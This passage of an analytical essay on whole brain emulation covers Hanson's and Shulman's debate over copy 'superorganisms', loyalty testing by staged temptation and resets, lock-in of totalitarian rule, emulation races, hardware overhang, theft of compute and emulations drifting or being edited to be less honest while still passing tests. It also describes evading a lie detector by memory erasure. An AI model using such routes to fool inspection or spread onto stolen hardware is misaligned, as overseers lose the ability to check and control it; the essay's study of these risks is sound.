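These forecasts depend on there being a labour market for emulations to take over. Hanson assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability when emulations arrive, but human-level AI now looks likely to come first. If AI does a lawyer's work for $5 an hour, even the first emulated lawyer could earn only $5 an hour, too little for anyone to profit from making it. Cheaper chips would lower the cost of running emulations, but they would also lower the cost of running the AI, which does not have to simulate every synapse.

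Human workers could face the same fall in wages even without emulations. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and finds that wages converge on the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. Hanson's derivation therefore still holds if other AI takes the place of emulations.

Emulations might keep some jobs where customers want a person to do the work. Bostrom suggests that a concert audience might care whether the performer actually feels the music. A ruler might also pay far above the market rate for emulated guards whose loyalty is known.

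### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman's 2010 paper explains how copying could produce such loyalty. People's productivity varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom. An employer could save an emulation's state regularly and pick the state in which it worked best. The employer would start every spur, or short-lived copy, from that state and delete it after its task to free the hardware for the next. For longer jobs, the employer would let one copy learn the background, save it again and start a new copy from that state for each part of the work. Shulman thinks this could increase output severalfold on short tasks.

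Deletion would also make large experiments affordable. A firm could teach thousands or millions of copies of one person by different methods, keep the best and use them as templates for the next generation. It could also alter the copies' software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most alterations would leave copies impaired or mentally ill, and the firm would delete them.

Testers can study motives in the same way. Every copy starts with the loyalties of the saved state it was made from, so testers can put some copies through staged temptations, monitor their software directly and learn how the others will behave. Their loyalties might change with experience, but deleting the copies after a short time would leave little chance for that.

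All these gains are easier to get if the copies accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members will accept it for shared aims. Some people already hold views about survival that could make them willing. In a 2009 survey that he cites, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards thinking that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might consent for a cause, as soldiers do. Shulman's argument needs only that some copies be willing, whether or not deletion harms them.

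Competition would then make the willing groups more common. At subsistence wages, a group that is even slightly more productive can outbid others for hardware, and emulations that insist on surviving can no longer afford to run. A government could forbid this, but its economy would grow more slowly. If one country's economy doubled every four weeks and a stricter rival's every five, and they started at the same size, the first would be about six times as large after a year. Shulman expects the stricter country to give up its rules or be overpowered.

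Superorganisms might also be more willing to go to war. Shulman imagines a first strike that destroys the enemy but provokes retaliation that kills 90 per cent of the attacker's population. That would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but a superorganism would restore the dead from backups on captured hardware and treat the loss much like the deletion of copies in a normal week.

A legal right to refuse deletion would protect emulations from their owners, but it could also unintentionally strengthen this effect. Bostrom points out that superorganisms gain most where deletion without consent is illegal, because other employers must then pay indefinitely for workers they no longer need. Superorganisms avoid that expense because their members consent to deletion. Cheap retirement at slow speed would shrink their advantage, which is another reason to provide it.

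### Hanson's reply

Hanson answers in *Shulman On Superorgs* that ordinary contracts, property rights and trade would capture most of these gains. An emulation could agree before copying that each copy starts with a set sum of money and ends when it can no longer pay. Emulations would have to accept such terms calmly, but that is a much weaker requirement than devotion to a group. They would need property rights anyway to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving them, and applying the same rules within a clan would require few extra resources.

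Hanson also thinks shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. Cells in a body and members of a small team cooperate closely, but nations and species cooperate much less. Parts of a large organisation adapt to different conditions, and their values adapt too. Restarting everyone from one template would prevent this but reduce innovation, because nobody knows how to merge what a thousand specialised copies have learned back into one mind. The copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Hanson concedes that workers trained from the same template would coordinate somewhat better, but he sees no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

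Hanson's argument is the more convincing one for ordinary firms, which can switch off a copy when its contract ends, whether or not it is loyal to the company. His argument is weaker for the people who enforce the contracts. A state cannot rely on a contract to stop its own army from seizing power, so it would pay a lot for soldiers with known loyalties. Guards and inspectors also need to innovate less than engineers do, so frequent resets would do less harm to their work.

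### Votes

Copying would also disrupt the elections that usually decide who commands those soldiers. A participant in the *Superintelligence 17* discussion observes that most people want everyone to have a vote, almost everyone to be free to reproduce, and nobody to be able to buy an election. Keeping all three would be hard once people can pay to create adults in minutes. At $1 an hour each, running ten million new voters for a whole election day would cost $240 million. Copying would also threaten a guaranteed income, which Bostrom expects would soon go bankrupt if copying were unlimited.

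Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly and suggests weighting votes by speed, though this requires intrusive monitoring. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, someone proposes giving each family of copies a fixed number of votes. But a copy that comes to disagree with its family has no say unless it can leave, and if leaving is easy, families can split up to gain votes.

### Officials who never change

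Dictatorships have been hard to sustain indefinitely because leaders die, officials retire, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours warns in its profile of whole brain emulation that digital people, who need not age or die, could cause value lock-in, in which one set of values permanently governs the future. In the worst case, these would be the values of a stable totalitarian state.

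A government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one tested official, and use Shulman's resets to replace each copy after a short period of work with a fresh one from the same saved state. No copy would serve long enough to become corrupt, sympathetic or disillusioned. The government could assign a copy to watch each resident. Shulman notes that such a force could maintain a permanent tyranny, but it could equally uphold a liberal constitution, ban dangerous weapons and stop the abuse of emulations.

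Cheap copying could also unite rival powers. Two states that distrust each other could send out joint inspection teams made of copies from both sides, running in software that both can examine. The inspectors could send only short public messages, and regular resets would erase any secrets they saw. Shulman thinks that using such teams on a larger scale could produce a singleton. Inspection has limits, though. Bostrom describes a leader who orders subordinates to cheat and hide it from her, then erases her own memory of the order and passes a lie detector.

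Hanson's point about inefficiency would matter much less once a singleton existed. Stale officials are a handicap against a rival that innovates, but a singleton has no rivals and could stay inefficient for as long as its resources lasted.

The mechanism assumes that emulations are cheap and that loyalty tests work. Even at $1 an hour, one watcher for each of ten million residents would cost about $88 billion a year, and any weakness the tests missed would be present in every police officer at once. Resets also hold only the officials' values constant. A copy restored from a ten-year-old backup knows nothing of the past decade, so somebody has to brief it, and whoever writes the briefing has great power over what it does. To lock in the values of the whole state, a regime would also have to prevent change in its leaders, or bind them by rules that the copies would enforce against them.

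Shulman therefore recommends selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations with great care, while humans can still influence their character. Even carefully selected emulations could make mistakes in judgement, so a constitution that relied on them would need a lawful way to replace the template, and the existing copies would have to be willing to stand down when it was replaced.

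## The race to build emulations and the problem of controlling them

Selecting the first emulations as carefully as Shulman recommends would take time, and a developer with a rival close behind may not want to wait. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an earlier decision, whether to speed up emulation research at all. He assumes that other AI could destroy humanity if its makers get its goals wrong, and asks whether that AI would be safer if emulations came first.

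### The considerations on each side

Benjamin Hilton's 2022 profile for 80,000 Hours adapts Bostrom's considerations, some of which favour emulation. An emulation would probably have much the same motives as the person it copies, whereas nobody can be sure what goals another AI has, if any. People have long experience of human minds, so they might understand an emulation better and notice sooner when something is wrong. Society would also get some warning, because researchers would very likely emulate worms before people.

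Emulations are a form of powerful AI, so research on them brings powerful AI closer. The same research could help companies build neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom considers less safe than other kinds. Neuromorphic AI might copy the brain's abilities without its motives. Even after emulations existed, somebody would probably still build other AI, because it could become more intelligent than emulations. Humanity would then have to get through two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to other AI.

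*Superintelligence 27*, the reading group's guide to this part of the chapter, describes another possible benefit, a slower transition. If emulations were only faster and more numerous people, everyone else would have more time to react, but rivals would also have more time to catch up, making a world of many competing powers more likely. The guide adds that progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt, in which case the transition would not be slow.

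The second transition could be milder than a single one because a new AI would have less of an advantage over fast, numerous emulations than over ordinary humans. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably reduces the risk of the first transition, but that the total risk across both transitions is unclear.

Suppose, for illustration, that other AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if it comes first, and that an emulation transition carries a 5 per cent risk of its own. If emulations come first, humanity avoids catastrophe with probability 0.95 × (1 − r), where r is the later risk from AI. To match the original 80 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, r can be at most 1 − 0.80/0.95, or about 15.8 per cent. Emulations would therefore have to reduce the AI risk by about a fifth to keep the total risk from rising.

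That assumes emulations arrive first. Suppose a programme to build them has a 30 per cent chance of success. Success halves the total risk from 20 to 10 per cent, while failure raises the AI risk to 25 per cent because AI companies use what the programme discovered. The total is then 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 25 = 20.5 per cent, which is worse than not trying. The programme would need more than a one-in-three chance of success to be worthwhile. But if failure added only a tenth of a percentage point to the AI risk, a 1 per cent chance would be enough. Whether the programme is worthwhile depends heavily on how useful its failure would be to AI developers.

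80,000 Hours is fairly confident that research on governing emulations could be important, but unsure whether accelerating the technology would be good. It thinks acceleration could be extremely valuable if other AI is very dangerous and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. The second condition is very hard to meet now that other AI is so far ahead. Governance research doesn't depend on emulation coming first, since emulations would need legal protection and oversight whenever they arrived.

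### What a failed programme would leave behind

A human emulation needs accurate models of many kinds of cell, in many regions of the brain, over timescales from milliseconds to weeks. Researchers will solve some of these problems much sooner than others, so they will probably have partial emulations, such as a patch of cortex that learns as a real one does, long before anyone can emulate a person. An AI company could take the learning method and train it on data of its choice. The company would not need the circuits that make people kind, whereas an emulation with human motives needs nearly all of them. If this is right, emulation research does harm along the way and makes people safer only if it succeeds completely.

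A programme could try to avoid this by working in secret, but it would have to keep a large staff quiet for many years. It could try to copy the brain without understanding it, as the 2008 roadmap hoped. But tools that can copy a whole brain can also copy a small piece of cortex. Modellers who cannot measure something will also be tempted to train the model until it performs well. Such training rewards competence more than resemblance to the brain, so the model becomes more capable and less human. Leaving out plasticity would hide how the brain learns, but the emulation would be of little use after a minute or so.

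Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Sandberg and the neuroscientist Randal Koene were less concerned. They concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much, because it does not necessarily require a better understanding of the brain's algorithms.

djbinder puts a number on the effect, and estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring human-level AI forward by about a day. Among the main advances in deep learning, he finds only two that owed much to neuroscience: the idea of a neural network, and an early design for recognising images. Most of the rest came from mathematics and engineering. He puts neuroscience's contribution to AI progress at about 3 per cent. The $100 million is about 7 per cent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience, and 3 per cent of 7 per cent of a year is 0.8 days. His range is 0.2 to 4 days.

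This is a reasonable estimate for a modest grant, but it doesn't address the argument about partial emulations. Neuroscience may have contributed little to AI so far because it hasn't progressed very far, and a project close to emulating a person would have progressed much further. Such a project would also cost much more, tens of billions of dollars by Schons's estimate. At djbinder's rate, $10 billion would bring AI forward by about 80 days, or by more than a year at the top of his range.

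Losing even a day of preparation for AI might matter, because djbinder's estimate of the benefit is also tiny. He thinks emulations could help mainly if governments halted AI development and the halt lasted until emulations were ready. He puts the chance that this happens and emulations are useful at 1 per cent. In that case, $100 million spent now would bring emulations forward by about nine days, which would raise the chance of having them before the halt collapsed by about 0.3 percentage points. Having them in time would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The expected reduction in risk is therefore three in a million (0.01 × 0.003 × 0.1). If an extra year of preparation would lower AI risk by one percentage point, losing a day would raise it by about 27 in a million, nine times the benefit. djbinder calls the acceleration of AI negligible, but on these figures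 it is large enough to make the investment harmful.

Some kinds of brain research are easier to defend. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) argues for mapping connectomes, even though he expects that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build brain-like AI, and that somebody probably would. He thinks the cortex and a few other regions run large, fairly uniform learning algorithms, which are what AI developers would want. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of small, idiosyncratic circuits that produce innate drives, including hunger and, he believes, the social instincts behind compassion.

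A wiring map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned and gives only indirect evidence of how it learned. A map of the hypothalamus would be much more informative, because its circuits all differ from one another and researchers have traced few of them. Byrnes wants scientists to understand compassion before they can reproduce the cortex, so that developers know how to give a brain-like AI the same drive.

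Byrnes is probably right that brain mapping helps safety more than it helps AI developers. But a map does not show what each circuit does, and he accepts that finding the relevant circuits would take a lot of interpretation and further experiments. It is also unclear how much a theory of human drives would help with AI built on other principles, as the leading systems now are.

### Hardware overhang and the incentive to race

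The order of discoveries also affects how suddenly emulations would arrive. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that emulation is safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. If slow progress in neuroscience or scanning delays emulation while chips keep getting cheaper, the result is a hardware overhang, in which there are enough computers to run very many emulations as soon as the first one works.

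Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, generated 100,000 scenarios from random assumptions about computing, scanning and neuroscience. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of them, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. When computing came last, $1 million of computing could run at most one emulation at the start. When something else came last, the same sum could often run many, with at least several billion in about a quarter of those scenarios and 10^16 or more in about a tenth. Sandberg warns that the inputs are largely his own guesses. When he used a different set of historical computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51 per cent of scenarios and computing in 32 per cent.

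If computing is the last obstacle to fall, people will see emulated animals long before anyone has enough computing power to emulate a human. If neuroscience is the last, the breakthrough could follow decades in which the field seemed stuck. The worm, whose connectome was mapped nearly 40 years ago, fits the second pattern. The warning period that 80,000 Hours hopes for could therefore be short.

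There is little overhang today. djbinder thinks the world's AI chips could run 2,000 emulations. At five times human speed, these would do as much thinking as 10,000 people, about the workforce of one large company. But if the stock of chips doubled every year, it could run two million emulations ten years later, even without more efficient methods of simulation. Nobody can build an emulation now, though by Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning this would be a fairly safe time for emulations to arrive.

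An overhang would also make a race more dangerous, because the first uploaded brain could quickly become "a vast population of hyperfast thinkers", as Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* puts it. A rival a few months behind might expect never to catch up, so both sides would be tempted to skip the animal trials that would reveal faulty plasticity. Eth and colleagues, in a 2013 paper that 80,000 Hours cites, were very uncertain whether the field would become cooperative or competitive, though they thought moderate cooperation most likely.

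Eckersley and Sandberg suggest, with less confidence, that it may help to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many scans would then be ready when the model worked, so the first emulations would be more numerous and presumably more varied. If scanning came last, a few brains might be the templates for nearly all emulations. Byrnes adds that stored human connectomes might let emulation arrive almost as soon as brain-like AI. But scanning early conflicts with the advice to hurry, because if the scans have to wait for the neuroscience, chips keep improving in the meantime and the overhang grows.

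Computer security determines who could use those chips. If owners can protect their computers, an emulation has to pay for its hardware, and its income limits how many copies it can run. If computing power is easy to steal, one group could spread its copies across other people's computers. In that case, Eckersley and Sandberg expect emulation to destabilise relations between states. They tentatively favour publishing the research and software openly, but only if the computers running emulations can be kept secure. That condition looks harder to meet now that AI agents can break into computer networks with little human help.

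The size of early emulations would give some protection against theft. To run a stolen emulation, a thief would need about 20,000 chips that could exchange data thousands of times a second, so a collection of hijacked home computers would not work. The thief would have to take over a large data centre without its owner noticing. This protection would weaken as emulations became cheaper to run.

### Whether human motives would survive

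A perfect emulation would start with the original person's motives, but early emulations would have errors. Bostrom points out that an emulation might need to be more accurate to preserve human values than to do useful work. If so, a company could have emulations good enough to sell before it had any that people should trust.

Errors in plasticity are the most worrying because they may not show at first. djbinder notes that patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment signalling tolerates considerable damage. Learning and emotion seem more sensitive. An emulation might therefore pass a long interview and then drift over the following weeks, perhaps into states that no biological brain could enter. One researcher told the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, that there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough"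 means for an emulation.

Copies would share the first emulation's faults, and running them faster would give those faults more time to develop. At five times human speed, an emulation would live through ten years during a two-year project. It would spend most of that time with other emulations, because people outside would seem to take five times as long to answer. Even a healthy person's loyalties could change in those conditions. Frequent resets would limit such changes but would raise the moral problem that Bradley and Saad describe.

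Self-modification is a larger threat. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", which is hard to improve one part at a time. But developers could try many variations, keep whichever worked best and copy it immediately. Salamon warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. In a race, developers would mostly select for performance, and a variation that made an emulation cleverer but slightly less honest might well pass their tests. djbinder expects such changes to be harder to interpret in an emulation than in an AI whose architecture the designers control.

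### Whether to trust a faithful copy

An emulation with no errors would still be a person, and 80,000 Hours notes that people can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel. Most people live among others of similar power who can stop them from doing harm. Someone with thousands of fast copies might be too powerful for others to stop, so their good record in ordinary life would be limited evidence of how the copies would behave.

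djbinder doubts that an emulation would be more trustworthy than other AI, because developers can see more of what happens inside an AI model and will have put far more effort into its design and testing. This conflicts with the hope that emulations would be easier to understand. A developer could read the state of every simulated neuron but could not yet translate it into thoughts. Experience of human behaviour would help with an unmodified emulation in familiar surroundings, and less and less as either changed. djbinder's comparison may be too favourable to other AI, though, since the methods for aligning and monitoring it are still imperfect.

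A group of emulations of many different people, able to check one another, would be safer than copies of one person, however carefully chosen. Someone outside the group should also control the hardware, at least at first.

### Emulations as builders of safe AI

Salamon and Shulman argue that emulation could give researchers more time to make other AI safe. Salamon imagines an arms race in which the leader is four years ahead, as she says the United States was with the atomic bomb. If the leader builds emulations that run at 1,000 times human speed, they would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to work on safety. Developers could test the emulated researchers repeatedly and give each a narrow role. They could design much of this system in advance because they already know roughly how people behave. From the emulations' perspective, computers would also improve more slowly, so they would have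 more time to study each generation of AI.

Salamon does not expect a world of emulations to last. Emulated researchers could build other AI faster than human researchers could, so a second transition, to that other AI, would follow unless research stopped. She thinks emulations would probably improve the odds of a good outcome, but is least sure that anyone could make them arrive before other AI. Better hardware, brain imaging and neuroscience would speed up brain-like AI as well as emulation.

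The extra time would be much shorter on djbinder's figures. His model of the brain advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and every chip must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each step can take at most 20 microseconds. Calculation uses about 11 of those, and communication needs some of the rest. At ten times human speed, the limit is 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the calculation. A four-year lead at five times human speed would give 20 years of work rather than 4,000. That would still be valuable, but the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, and a developer in a race would probably choose the AI. Emulations would have time to help only if everyone stopped improving other AI while researchers built the emulations.

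Even a slow emulation might be useful. A reviewer of Byrnes's post suggests that an AI could study one to infer what humans value. djbinder replies that language models have already learned a lot about human values from human writing, and that researchers can interview living people instead of killing them to scan their brains. An emulation would offer more, since it would act on its values as well as describe them, but it would probably come too late to guide the first decisions about advanced AI.
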